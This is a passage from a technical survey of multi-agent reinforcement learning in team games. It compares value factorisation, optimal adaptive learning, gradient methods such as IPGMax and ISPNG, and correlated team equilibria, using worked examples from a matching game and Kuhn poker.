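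QMIX can represent more payoff functions than VDN. Suppose two teammates earn 8 if both pick B, 1 if they differ and 0 if both pick A. QMIX can represent this exactly, but VDN cannot, because it adds up a separate value for each teammate's action, which would require 0 + 8 to equal 1 + 1. With equal amounts of data on all four joint actions, VDN's best fit gives 6.5 for both picking B. That is still the highest of the four values, so the team picks the right actions in this game. But if the team first had to choose between playing this game and a sure reward of 7, a team using VDN would wrongly take the 7.

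Neither method can represent the matching game against a fair coin, where the team's expected payoff is 1/2 when the teammates' actions match and 0 otherwise. If a monotonic mixer could represent it, teammate 1 would have either Q₁(1) ≥ Q₁(0) or Q₁(0) ≥ Q₁(1).

- If Q₁(1) ≥ Q₁(0), switching teammate 1 from 0 to 1 cannot lower the joint value. But if teammate 2 picks 0, this switch lowers it from 1/2 to 0.
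- If Q₁(0) ≥ Q₁(1), switching from 1 to 0 cannot lower the joint value. But if teammate 2 picks 1, this switch also lowers it from 1/2 to 0.

Both cases are contradictory. The same argument rules out any game in which a teammate's ranking of its actions reverses with its partner's choice.

A poor fit can still lead to a good decision. With equal data on all four joint actions, VDN estimates 1/4 for each, which gives the teammates no reason to match. QMIX has several equally accurate fits, each with a squared error of 1/6 summed over the four joint actions. In one, both teammates prefer 1, and the mixer assigns 1/2 to both choosing 1 and 1/6 to each of the other three joint actions. In another, teammate 1 prefers 1 and teammate 2 prefers 0, so they never match.

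The data do not stay equal, however, because the team mostly plays the joint action it currently favours. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study which joint actions are stable. A joint action is stable if a learner that favours it still favours it after refitting its values. They prove that the joint actions with the lowest payoff are never stable for an ideal QMIX if exploration is uniform over joint actions and its rate is small enough. In the matching game these are the mismatched pairs, so QMIX can settle only on a match.

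Games with more than two payoff levels offer no such protection. QMIX may settle on any stable joint action, and the best one may not be stable. Tao and colleagues find related flaws in three methods designed to overcome QMIX's limits:

- With WQMIX, which gives less weight to errors on inferior actions, the best joint action is sometimes unstable for every choice of weight.
- QPLEX keeps the best joint action once it has found it, but can also settle on inferior ones.
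- With ResQ, the best joint action is the only stable one, but only weakly, so the team can find it and lose it again.

Rashid and colleagues point out that when observations are private, a teammate who cannot tell two states apart may rank its actions wrongly in one of them, and the mixer cannot correct this. FM3Q applies value factorisation to two teams that learn at the same time.

### Optimal adaptive learning

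In *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (2002), Wang and Sandholm prove that their algorithm, optimal adaptive learning, converges with probability 1 to an optimal Nash equilibrium, the best joint policy, in any team Markov game. A team Markov game is a cooperative game with a visible state, and a team faces one when its opponents' fixed policy is treated as part of the environment.

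Each teammate estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from experience and uses them to calculate Q(s, a) for every joint action. In each state, it then builds a virtual game that gives a reward of 1 for the joint actions with the highest value and 0 for all others. This removes the penalties that keep teams in bad equilibria. In the climbing game from the previous section, teammates who both pick B receive 7, and if one of them switches to A, the team's reward drops by 37. In the virtual game, they receive 1 if both pick A and 0 otherwise, so a teammate whose partner picks B loses nothing by trying A.

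The teammates still have to coordinate on one of the best joint actions. Each looks at a random sample of recent plays in the current state and chooses a best response to its partners' actions in that sample, breaking ties at random. The sampling keeps them from miscoordinating forever. In the matching game, suppose teammate 1 has been picking 0 and teammate 2 has been picking 1. If both always responded to the last play, both would switch every time and never match. With random samples from a varied history, one will sometimes switch while the other stays, and they will match.

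An extra rule keeps teammates coordinated once they have found an optimal joint action. If a teammate's sample contains an optimal joint action and its partners never change their actions in that sample, the teammate repeats its own part of the most recent optimal play. Without this rule, several actions may be equally good responses, and choosing among them at random could break the coordination.

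Estimates contain noise, so equally good joint actions will rarely have exactly equal estimated values. The algorithm therefore counts a joint action as optimal if its estimated value is within a tolerance of the highest. The tolerance shrinks to zero so that inferior actions don't remain in the virtual game, but it shrinks more slowly than the estimation error to keep teammates from mistakenly excluding an optimal action.

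The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and teammates who see the state and one another's actions. The team must try every joint action in every state infinitely often while exploring less and less. The memory of recent plays must also be long enough relative to the sample size.

These requirements limit the method to small games. Eleven players with ten actions each would have to estimate a hundred billion values for every state, and trying each joint action a hundred times would take ten trillion visits to each state. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't bound how far the team will be from convergence after a finite amount of training.

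A method from 2000 by Lauer and Riedmiller avoids the table of joint actions, but its guarantee rarely applies against an opponent who randomises. As Rashid and colleagues describe it, each teammate ignores any experience that would lower its estimate of an action. The method finds the best joint policy if the environment is deterministic and only one joint action is optimal. If the opponent in the matching game picks 1 with probability 0.9, matching on 0 wins 90% of the time and matching on 1 only 10%. Both sometimes earn 1, so the method gives them the same value. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also uses estimates that converge to the highest possible reward, but only to decide what to explore.

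### Recent guarantees of the best joint policy

In June 2025, *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* described convergence to a global optimum as an open question for multi-agent reinforcement learning in general. Optimal adaptive learning already guaranteed this convergence for small games with a visible state. The question remains open for neural-network methods in large games, but work from 2025 and 2026 has extended the guarantees to some cases with more structure.

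*Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) lets some teammates condition their actions on those of others. In its example, three teammates stand in a line and earn 2 if all pick 0 and 1.2 if all pick 1. With separate policies, they can get stuck picking 1 because nobody gains by changing alone. With action dependencies, teammate 2 responds to teammate 1's action, and teammate 3 to teammate 2's. Both learn the best reply to every action they might see, including actions that the team currently never takes. Teammate 1 then gains by switching to 0 because the others will follow.

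This would always work if every teammate could see the actions of all those before it, but the last of eleven players with ten actions each would need a reply to each of ten billion combinations. Ding and colleagues show that fewer links are enough when the team's value is a sum of terms that each involve only two teammates. A coordination graph joins each pair that shares a term, and each teammate needs to see the action of every earlier teammate joined to it or to anyone after it. If the graph is a line and teammates act in order along it, that is just the previous teammate, so ten replies per state are enough. But the trap at 1.2 remains if the links are chosen badly, for example if teammates 1 and 3 both act first and only teammate 2 responds.

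Their algorithm improves one teammate's replies at a time and reaches the best joint policy in finitely many steps. It requires a visible state, exact values stored in tables, and a correct coordination graph. At every update, each teammate must either have a single best reply or keep its current reply if that is already among the best. The need for a correct graph is the most restrictive condition in long games, because future rewards may not split into pairwise terms even when present rewards do.

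The final policy is deterministic, so teammates who see the full state can work out one another's actions in advance and play without communicating. In the matching game against a fair coin, teammate 2 learns to copy teammate 1, and the pair earns 1/2.

Experiments with known graphs agree with the theorem. In one-round games with star, ring, tree and mesh graphs, both the reduced and the full sets of links led to the best result, while separate policies often did not. The gains were small for nine traffic lights with only local information. On a hard StarCraft map, Ding and colleagues had to invent a coordination graph. QMIX did better with the reduced links than with none, but worse with all of them, possibly because the larger policies need more data.

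Tao and colleagues take a different route and run QMIX in several rounds for each decision. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | Teammate 2 picks A | Teammate 2 picks B | Teammate 2 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate 1 picks A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Teammate 1 picks B | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| Teammate 1 picks C | −12 | 0 | 5 |

In the first round, both agents settle on C, which is worth 5. The next round subtracts 5 from every payoff and replaces negative results with zero. The only positive payoff left is 3, for both picking A, so the agents find that choice in the second round. The process stops when a round brings no improvement.

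After the subtraction, every joint action no better than the previous choice is among those with the lowest payoff. Joint actions with the lowest payoff are never stable, so each round must improve on the last. With finitely many actions, the team reaches the best joint action after finitely many rounds. The proof requires a mixer that always finds its best possible fit, and comparing rounds requires accurate estimates of joint values. Each teammate also needs to know the whole team's choice from the previous round, which may require communication if observations are private.

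Tao and colleagues tested the method on random games in which the team earned a positive reward only if everyone agreed. With five actions each, three teammates found the best joint action every time, and five teammates usually did. With five teammates and eight actions each, only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions had a positive reward. The method no longer found the best one reliably, though it still beat the other methods. The theorem does not cover how a learner finds such rare rewards.

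A weaker guarantee is that the learned joint policy comes within a known distance of the best one. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) proves such a bound for rewards with diminishing returns, where a teammate's contribution is worth less the more the others have already done. For example, two robots searching the same ground find little more than one. The bound does not cover the games in which coordination is hardest, such as the matching game, where the opposite holds because picking 1 is worth something only if the partner also picks 1.

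| Method | Guarantee against a fixed opponent | Main assumptions | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent policy gradient | Nash equilibrium among teammates | Visible state, exact gradients, small steps | Each teammate handles only its own actions |
| Sequential updates (HATRPO, HAPPO) | Return never falls; limit points are Nash equilibria | Visible state, exact advantages and maximisation, separate policies, random order | Neural versions tested with up to 27 teammates, without the exact guarantee |
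| VDN and QMIX | Individual best actions form the best joint action under the learned values, which may be wrong | True values must fit a sum (VDN) or a monotonic mixer (QMIX) for an exact fit | Choosing an action takes time proportional to team size |
| Optimal adaptive learning | Best joint policy with probability 1, in the limit | Visible state and actions, finite game, endless exploration of every joint action | Small games only, since the table has kⁿ entries per state |
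| Action dependency graphs | Best joint policy in finitely many steps | Visible state, exact values, correct coordination graph, consistent handling of ties | Depends on how many links the graph requires |
| Multi-round QMIX | Best joint action in finitely many rounds | Accurate joint values, ideal mixer, little exploration, spread evenly over joint actions | Reliable with three teammates and five actions, but not with five teammates and eight |

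## Can a team find an equilibrium by gradient steps on its worst-case value?

Cooperative learning against a fixed opponent raises V(x, y), but in the matching game this leads the team away from its equilibrium policy. To raise the worst-case value φ(x) instead, the team can train against a single opponent who finds a new best response after every small change in the team's policy. This method reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in polynomial time, but not necessarily the team-maxmin equilibrium (TME).

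### One small step, then a new best response

IPGMax (Independent Policy GradientMax), which Kalogiannis and colleagues introduced in their 2022 paper, applies this idea to Markov games with one opponent:

1. The opponent computes a best response y to the team's current policy x. Since x is fixed for the moment, this means solving an ordinary Markov decision process.
2. Each teammate takes one step of independent policy gradient against y, with step size η and without communicating.
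3. After repeating these two steps for T rounds, the algorithm selects one of the team policies it has visited.
4. A linear program finds an opponent policy that forms an approximate Nash equilibrium with the selected team policy.

Within each round, the opponent is part of the environment and the team faces a cooperative problem. The team takes only one small step towards solving that problem before the opponent responds again. If the team solved it completely in each round, the teammates in the matching game would keep switching numbers and the opponent would keep following them.

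Suppose the teammates in the matching game pick 1 with probabilities p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.6. They earn 0.54 on average if the opponent picks 0 and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 if the opponent picks 1, so the opponent picks 1 and the worst-case value φ is 0.04. The team then earns (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which has slope −(1 − p₂) = −0.4 in p₁ and −(1 − p₁) = −0.1 in p₂. A gradient step of size 0.1 lowers p₁ to 0.86 and p₂ to 0.59, which raises the worst-case value to 0.14 × 0.41, or about 0.057.

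(This calculation steps directly in p₁ and p₂. IPGMax adjusts the probabilities of both actions and then projects them so that they add up to 1, which halves the step here and gives 0.049.)

### Kinks and the Moreau envelope

Over the next six rounds, φ climbs to 0.232. In the eighth round it falls to 0.211, because the step takes p₁ + p₂ from 1.026 to 0.928. The opponent prefers action 1 when this sum is above 1 and action 0 when it is below, so the team has stepped past the point where the opponent's best response changes.

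φ has a kink at such points because it is the smallest of several smooth functions, one for each deterministic opponent policy, and its slope jumps where a different function becomes the smallest. If both teammates pick 1 with probability 1/2 + t, then φ = (1/2 − |t|)², so the slope in t switches from +1 to −1 at t = 0, which is the TME. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the sum p₁ + p₂ keeps jumping from one side of 1 to the other, but it stays within 0.1 of 1 after the first crossing. Smaller steps make these jumps smaller. The difference between p₁ and p₂ shrinks by 10% each round when the step size is 0.1.

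Kinks break the usual proof that gradient ascent converges, which relies on slopes that change gradually. Both the Markov-game paper and the 2023 paper by Anagnostides and colleagues on one-round games therefore track a smoothed version of φ called the Moreau envelope. For a team that maximises, it is

E(x) = max over x′ of [ φ(x′) − ℓ‖x − x′‖² ],

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two policies and ℓ is a limit on how fast the slopes of V can change. The policy x′ that attains the maximum is the proximal point of x. It is where the team would go if it could jump anywhere but had to pay for the squared distance.

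In the matching game, ℓ = 1 is large enough. When both teammates pick 1 with the same probability, the envelope works out as follows:

| Each teammate's probability of picking 1 | φ | Proximal point | Envelope E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Near the TME, the envelope is the parabola 1/4 − 2t², which has no kink. A policy is its own proximal point exactly when it is a stationary point of φ, so the distance d between a policy and its proximal point measures how far the policy is from stationary. Kalogiannis and colleagues call a policy ε-nearly stationary if d is at most ε.

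Although φ can fall in some rounds, the envelope makes steady progress. If no gradient is longer than L, one round raises E by at least

2ηℓ²d² − η²ℓL².

The first term is the gain from moving towards the proximal point, and the second bounds the loss from overshooting. Halving the step size halves the gain but quarters the bound on the loss. With η = ℓε²/L², the envelope E rises by at least ℓ³ε⁴/L² in every round where d exceeds ε. Since E cannot exceed the team's highest possible payoff, the team reaches an ε-nearly stationary policy within a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε⁴.

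By this argument, such a policy appears in some round, but not necessarily the last one. Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that the algorithm can find one with high probability by sampling a few rounds at random.

### Why a stationary policy extends to a Nash equilibrium

The proof that a TME is part of a Nash equilibrium also applies to other stationary points of φ, for a reason we can see in the slopes of φ.

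Take a one-round game and let the team move from x a small way towards another independent policy x′. Against a given opponent action b, the payoff changes at the rate

Σ [ V(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ, b) − V(x, b) ], summed over the teammates i.

Each term is what one teammate would gain by switching alone. The slope of φ in this direction is the smallest such sum over the opponent's best responses to x. If x is stationary, this slope is never positive, so for every x′ the opponent has a best response to x that makes the sum zero or less.

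The sum is linear in x′ and in the opponent's probabilities, so the duality argument used for the TME gives the opponent a single mixture y* of best responses that works for every x′. No teammate can then gain by switching alone, so (x, y*) is a Nash equilibrium.

At the TME of the matching game, the slope in p₁ is +1/2 if the opponent picks 0 and −1/2 if the opponent picks 1, and the same holds for p₂. If the opponent picks each action with probability 1/2, both slopes average to zero. At a kink, the opponent has several best responses to mix, and the opponent's equilibrium strategy is the mixture that leaves no teammate with an incentive to deviate.

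If x is only ε-nearly stationary, the same reasoning applies at its proximal point, where no slope of φ exceeds 2ℓε. Moving back to x changes payoffs by an amount proportional to ε. Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that no player can gain more than a multiple of ε by deviating, and that a linear program finds the opponent's strategy in polynomial time.

### The extension theorem for Markov games

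In a Markov game, the opponent's policy also affects which states the players visit, so the payoff is no longer linear in that policy. Kalogiannis and colleagues handle this by writing the search for the proximal point as an optimisation problem. Its variables are the team policy x and a value v(s) for every state. With signs changed for a maximising team, the problem is to maximise

Σ ρ(s)v(s) − ℓ‖x − x̂‖²

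subject to

v(s) ≤ r(s, x, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, x, b)v(s′) for every state s and opponent action b.

x̂ is the policy that IPGMax selected, ρ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and r and P are averages over the team's randomised actions. The constraints limit the value of each state to what the team would get if the opponent took its most damaging action there. For a fixed x, the highest values that satisfy the constraints are the worst-case values, so the solution for x is the proximal point of x̂.

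Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier λ(s, b), a number that measures how much the constraint holds the objective back. These multipliers contain the opponent's equilibrium policy:

- The conditions for an optimal v say that the multipliers of a state add up to its starting probability plus the discounted flow into it from other states. They can therefore serve as discounted counts of how often the opponent takes action b in state s, and dividing each by the total for its state gives a policy.
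- A multiplier is positive only where its constraint holds exactly, so this policy uses only best responses.
- The conditions for an optimal x say that no teammate can improve against this policy to first order, apart from an error proportional to ε. As with independent policy gradient, this means that no teammate can gain much by any deviation.

Such multipliers are not guaranteed to exist when constraints multiply variables together, as these do, and a large part of the proof shows that they exist here. The algorithm has x̂ but not its exact proximal point, so it solves a linear program with slightly loosened constraints. This program always has a solution, which still gives an approximate Nash equilibrium.

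The theorem extends to teammates with different rewards if a single potential function tracks what each gains by changing policy. It does not extend to several opponents who randomise independently. In June 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium with two players on each side is as hard as in games without team structure. A comparable guarantee for two opponents is therefore unlikely.

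### Running time

IPGMax runs in time polynomial in the number of states, 1/(1 − γ), 1/ε, and the sum of all the players' action counts. Its bound on the number of rounds is

T = 512 S⁸D⁴(ΣAᵢ + B)⁴ / [ε⁴(1 − γ)¹²],

where S is the number of states, Aᵢ and B are the action counts of teammate i and the opponent, and D compares how often the players visit each state with how often they start there.

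If eleven teammates and one opponent have ten actions each, there are 120 actions in total. Adding a twelfth teammate with ten actions raises the total to 130 and the bound by about 38%. It would also multiply the number of joint actions that a central controller for the whole team has to consider by ten.

The saving depends on calculating expected payoffs efficiently. A complete payoff table has an entry for every joint action, so just reading it takes time proportional to the product of the players' action counts. Both papers therefore assume that the game has a compact description or that the algorithm can obtain expected payoffs some other way.

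Polynomial time can still be very long. For a single round of the matching game with ε = 0.1, the formula gives an upper bound of 6.6 billion training rounds, although the larger steps used above came close to the TME in seven training rounds. In a repeated game with γ = 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γ)¹² alone is a trillion. These are worst-case bounds, so they are a poor guide to how long training usually takes.

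### When gradient ascent stops at a bad equilibrium

In the matching game's bad equilibrium, all three players pick 1. The slopes −(1 − p₂) and −(1 − p₁) are both zero there, so IPGMax never leaves it. The linear program correctly gives always picking 1 as the opponent's strategy, and the team keeps earning 0.

In one-round games, gradient steps can stop at any Nash equilibrium. The opponent's strategy in a Nash equilibrium uses only best responses, and no teammate can gain against it by changing policy alone. The slope of φ in any direction is at most the teammates' total gain against that strategy, so it cannot be positive. The stationary points of φ are therefore exactly the team policies that occur in Nash equilibria, from the best for the team (the TME) to the worst.

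Whether a team gets stuck depends on the game. In the matching game, the bad equilibrium is unstable. If both teammates start by picking 1 with probability 0.999 and use a step size of 0.1, the gap between that probability and 1 grows by 10% a round, and they reach the TME after about 65 rounds. But an algorithm that accepts any nearly stationary policy could stop before reaching the TME. When both pick 1 with probability 0.95, no player can gain more than 0.05 by deviating, but the team's worst-case value is only 0.0025, or 1% of its value at the TME.

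Gradient ascent on φ can converge to a bad equilibrium. For example, the cooperative game from the previous section with rewards of 1 and 2 becomes an adversarial team game if we add an opponent with only one action. φ is then the team's return, so gradient ascent can get stuck at the lower reward, as before.

A team can try several starting policies and keep the result with the highest φ. Computing φ takes one best-response calculation per result. This may help in practice, but it cannot guarantee a TME in polynomial time unless P = NP, because finding one is NP-hard.

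### Learning without a model

The linear program in IPGMax requires the rewards and transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learner usually does not know. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) removes the linear program. Its algorithm, ISPNG (Independent Stochastic Policy-Nested-Gradient), learns from sampled play, and each player observes only the state and its own rewards and actions.

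The method describes the opponent's behaviour by its visitation measure λ(s, b), the expected discounted number of times that the opponent takes action b in state s. For a fixed team policy x, the team's return is

Σ λ(s, b) r(s, x, b), summed over states and opponent actions.

The return is linear in λ but not in the opponent's policy. As long as every state can occur, λ and the policy are interchangeable, because dividing λ(s, b) by the total of λ for state s recovers the probability that the opponent plays b in s.

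A linear function can have many minimisers, which is why φ has kinks. ISPNG adds a regulariser, so the opponent minimises

Σ λ(s, b) r(s, x, b) + (ν/2) Σ λ(s, b)²,

where ν is a small positive number. The squares penalise an opponent who concentrates on a few actions, and they make the best response unique. In the matching game, λ consists of the probabilities 1 − q and q, and the unique best response is

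q = 1/2 + (p₁ + p₂ − 1)/(2ν), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The opponent's q now shifts gradually from 0 to 1 as p₁ + p₂ passes through 1. When the teammates toss fair coins, the formula gives the opponent's equilibrium strategy, q = 1/2, without a linear program.

The team can use Danskin's theorem to find the direction of its gradient step. If the opponent's best response is unique, the gradient of the minimised function equals the gradient with that response held fixed, because a small adjustment to an optimal response changes its value only to second order. The theorem applies to the return plus the regulariser, but the teammates follow the gradient of the return alone because they cannot see the opponent's actions and so cannot calculate how their policies affect the regulariser. A small ν limits the resulting error.

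The table compares an ordinary best response with a regularised one, using ν = 0.2, exact slopes and the same starting point and step size as before:

| Round | φ with an ordinary best response | φ with a regularised best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 7 | 0.232 | 0.211 |
| 8 | 0.211 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| 20 | 0.203 | 0.250 |

The regularised run is slower at first but then settles at the TME instead of jumping across the kink. The value of ν has to suit the step size. At ν = 0.04, the opponent's response would again change so sharply that a step size of 0.1 would overshoot.

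### Weaker smoothness and taking turns

In longer games, the team's policy affects which states the players reach, and so which visitation measures are available to the opponent. This makes the regularised function less smooth than in the matching game. ISPNG's analysis shows only that the gradient is 1/2-Hölder continuous, meaning that if the team's policy changes by a distance δ, the gradient changes by at most a constant times √δ. A policy change of 0.0001 could therefore change the gradient by up to 0.01 times the constant, whereas the usual condition, Lipschitz continuity, would limit the change to 0.0001 times the constant.

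Projected gradient ascent still works, but the steps must be smaller. For a fixed constant, the number of steps needed to reach an ε-approximate stationary point grows like 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² under Lipschitz continuity. The total number of steps is higher because the constant grows like 1/ν, and ν must be small for the regularised game to resemble the original.

The team and the opponent also have to take turns updating their policies. While the team's policy stays fixed, the opponent trains by policy gradient until close to the regularised best response. The teammates then estimate their gradients from a new batch of games and take one step each. If all the players updated continually, the opponent would be responding to outdated policies and the slope of φ would be the wrong one to follow. Every player also keeps a small minimum probability on each action so that rare actions don't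 make the estimates too noisy.

ISPNG returns policies for which no player can gain more than ε on average by deviating alone. The theorem bounds both the number of steps and the number of samples by a polynomial in

1/ε, n, |S|, Σ|Aᵢ| + |B|, D, 1/(1 − γ) and 1/min ρ(s),

where n is the number of teammates, |S| the number of states, |Aᵢ| and |B| the action counts, and D the coefficient that compares visits with starting probabilities. The last term means that every state must have some chance of being the starting state, and learning can take much longer if one of them is a very unlikely start.

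As with IPGMax, the guarantee is only for a Nash equilibrium, which may not be the TME. The opponent also has to follow the training procedure by waiting its turn and using the regulariser. A designer who trains both sides in a simulator can easily arrange this, but a real adversary has no reason to comply.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger results for one player against one opponent. In a convex Markov game, a player's utility can be any concave function of how often it takes each action in each state. For example, a robot could earn more for spreading its visits across many states, which a fixed reward per step cannot express.

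They prove that the regularised best response is Lipschitz continuous in this setting. The improvement over ISPNG comes from analysing the players' policies directly, because one player's choice affects which visitation measures are available to the other but not which policies are. A nested method, in which one player takes many steps for each step of the other, reaches an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in a number of iterations proportional to ε^(−5.5). The bound for an alternating method, in which the players take turns making one step, is proportional to ε^(−6).

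In repeated rock-paper-scissors with an extra, useless action, both methods reduced exploitability to a low but nonzero level across 100 random starts. More regularisation made learning faster but left the final policies more exploitable.

The alternating method is attractive because it does not need a near-perfect response before every step. The IPGMax and ISPNG papers both left open whether such a method could work for teams. The 2025 proof does not settle this, because it relies on each side's stationary policies being optimal against a fixed opponent. That holds for a single player, but two teammates can be stuck at a policy they could improve only by changing together. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) develops policy gradient methods for Markov games with still more general utilities.

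*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) instead uses regret as the objective, in team games where the opponents know something the team does not, such as where a flag is hidden. For each possible location, the team's regret is how much more it could have earned by knowing the location, with the opponents' policy held fixed. In a minimax-regret equilibrium, the team minimises its largest regret over all locations, while the opponents play a best response for each one. A variant called PR-MRE gives less weight to locations that the team has good reason to consider unlikely.

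A policy with low regret can still have a low worst-case value. One of their examples has three possible situations and an opponent with only one action. When the probability of the rarest situation could be anything up to 15%, the PR-MRE policy had a worst-case payoff of 0.435, compared with 0.627 for a policy that maximised the worst-case payoff directly. The PR-MRE policy had a higher average payoff over the allowed probabilities, at 0.735 compared with 0.696, but a team that wants protection against the worst case would choose the policy that maximises the worst-case payoff.

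Their existence theorem requires a payoff that is concave in the team's strategy and convex in the opponents'. The payoff generally violates this condition when teammates' policies are independent, as with the product p₁p₂ in the matching game, but satisfies it when strategies are probability distributions over joint plans. Aggarwal and How also prove that, in finite games, an exact algorithm that adds best responses to a list of strategies reaches a PR-MRE in finitely many rounds. This guarantee does not cover the version they train with deep reinforcement learning, because that version measures regret only against policies it has already found.

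## What does a random signal shared before play change?

Gradient ascent on the worst-case value φ can stop at a poor equilibrium because φ is not concave when teammates randomise separately. If all teammates see a random signal before play and their opponents do not, the team can act as one player in a two-player zero-sum game. The solution of that game is the team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation (TMECor). *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) defined TMECor for games with several moves.

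### A saddle point over joint plans

A plan names one action for every situation that a player can tell apart from the others, and a joint plan σ contains one plan for each teammate. A correlated team policy μ gives each joint plan a probability μ(σ). The team draws a joint plan before play, and each teammate follows its own part. If the opposing side uses plan b with probability y(b), the team earns

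V(μ, y) = Σ μ(σ) y(b) V(σ, b), summed over all σ and b.

Each V(σ, b) is a fixed number, so V is linear in μ when y is fixed and linear in y when μ is fixed. Such a function is bilinear. In the matching game, a single variable, the probability μ(1, 1) that both teammates pick 1, replaces the product p₁p₂:

V(μ, y) = μ(1, 1)(1 − q) + μ(0, 0)q.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem now applies, so the duality gap closes:

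max over μ of min over y of V(μ, y) = min over y of max over μ of V(μ, y).

A TMECor is a pair (μ*, y*) such that, for every μ and y,

V(μ, y*) ≤ V(μ*, y*) ≤ V(μ*, y).

A TMECor is therefore a team Nash equilibrium. If there are several opponents, they need their own secret signal to play y*. All TMECors of a game have the same value, and the team's policy from one is also in equilibrium with the opponent's policy from any other. The Nash equilibria of the matching game without a signal have neither property.

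With a shared signal, the team can guarantee at least as much as at the TME, because an independent policy is also a distribution over joint plans. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2018), in *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*, describe a team's strategy by how much it contributes to the probability of each possible ending. They prove that the contributions correlated teams can produce are exactly the mixtures of those independent teams can produce.

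### What a signal is worth in longer games

In the matching game, the signal helps the teammates agree. It can also let them share a secret in public, as in an example from *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). One teammate sees a random bit and announces 0 or 1 to everybody. The other teammate and the opponent then each guess the bit. The team wins 1 if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong, and otherwise loses 1.

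Without a shared signal, an informative announcement hurts the team because the opponent can use it too. The team does best by announcing nothing useful and guessing, which wins a quarter of the time and gives a value of −1/2. If the teammates share a secret coin flip, the first can announce the true bit on heads and the opposite bit on tails. The second can always decode the announcement, but the opponent learns nothing from it and guesses correctly half the time, so the value rises to 0.

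Communicating during play can help the team even more. Celli and Gatti prove that the team's value with communication during play is at least its value with a signal beforehand, which in turn is at least its value with neither. The three values can differ widely. For example, suppose the matching game has a third teammate, a spy who takes no action but sees the opponent's choice. If the spy can tell the others, the team always wins. With only a shared coin it wins half the time, and with separate coins a quarter of the time. In randomly generated games, however, Celli and Gatti found that teams lost very little by not communicating during play.

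Farina and colleagues measured the value of a signal in three-player Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with one card each and one round of betting. Two players colluded against the one who acts second. With a four-card deck, the team earned about 0.034 chips per hand with a signal and 0.024 without. With a seven-card deck, it earned about 0.033 with a signal and 0.020 without. These figures are approximate because the solver for independent strategies had not proved its answers optimal after 15 hours, and a shorter run of the method for correlated strategies gave only 0.026 for the four-card game.

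### The number of joint plans

The linear program that finds μ* has one variable for every joint plan, and the number of joint plans grows exponentially with the number of situations the teammates can face. In three-card Kuhn poker, the two teammates can face 24 situations with two actions each, so they have 2²⁴ (about 17 million) joint plans. With twelve cards, they can face 96 situations and have about 8 × 10²⁸ joint plans, although the game tree has only 33,001 nodes. Many of these plans differ only in situations that the plans rule out, but removing the duplicates does not stop the exponential growth.

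Celli and Gatti prove that some TMECor uses no more joint plans than the opponent has sequences of actions. In three-card Kuhn poker, the team therefore needs at most 25 of its 17 million joint plans, but finding them is the hard part. The bound holds because a linear program that has an optimal solution has one with no more nonzero variables than constraints, and here the number of constraints depends on the opponent's options.

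### Soft Team Actor-Critic

A learner can avoid listing joint plans by learning what to do for each value of a signal. Celli, Bongo and colleagues (2019), in *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Soft Team Actor-Critic (STAC), which works this way:

1. At the start of each episode, a signaler draws one of S equally likely signals ξ and shows it to all teammates. The signal stays the same until the episode ends.
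2. Each teammate chooses actions from its own policy π(a | s; ξ), which depends on its private observations and the signal.
3. The learner stores each step of play together with the signal, and trains on batches that contain equally many samples for each signal.

The training method is soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward so that policies do not become deterministic too early. During training, a shared critic receives the private information of all teammates. The signal enters through hypernetworks, which produce the weights of another network, so each signal gives the teammates a different policy. All teammates share the policy's hypernetworks, and Celli and colleagues found this sharing essential for teammates to interpret the signals the same way.

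The signals mean nothing at first. To see how they can acquire a meaning, write x_ξ for the independent policy that the team uses after signal ξ. The team's return is the average

V = (1/S) Σ V(x_ξ, y), summed over the signals.

In the matching game, the slope of the team's expected payoff with respect to the first teammate's probability of picking 1 after signal ξ is proportional to p₂(ξ) − q. Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin, and both teammates start out more likely to pick 1 after signal A and 0 after signal B. Learning then strengthens these tendencies until they always pick 1 after A and 0 after B. This instability can lead teammates to the TMECor when they share a signal, but without one it drives them away from the TME and makes them predictable.

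But the team could also learn to choose the same number for both signals. Apart from shared network weights, the policies for different signals affect each other only through the opponent, so the team has no reason to correct the imbalance until the opponent exploits it.

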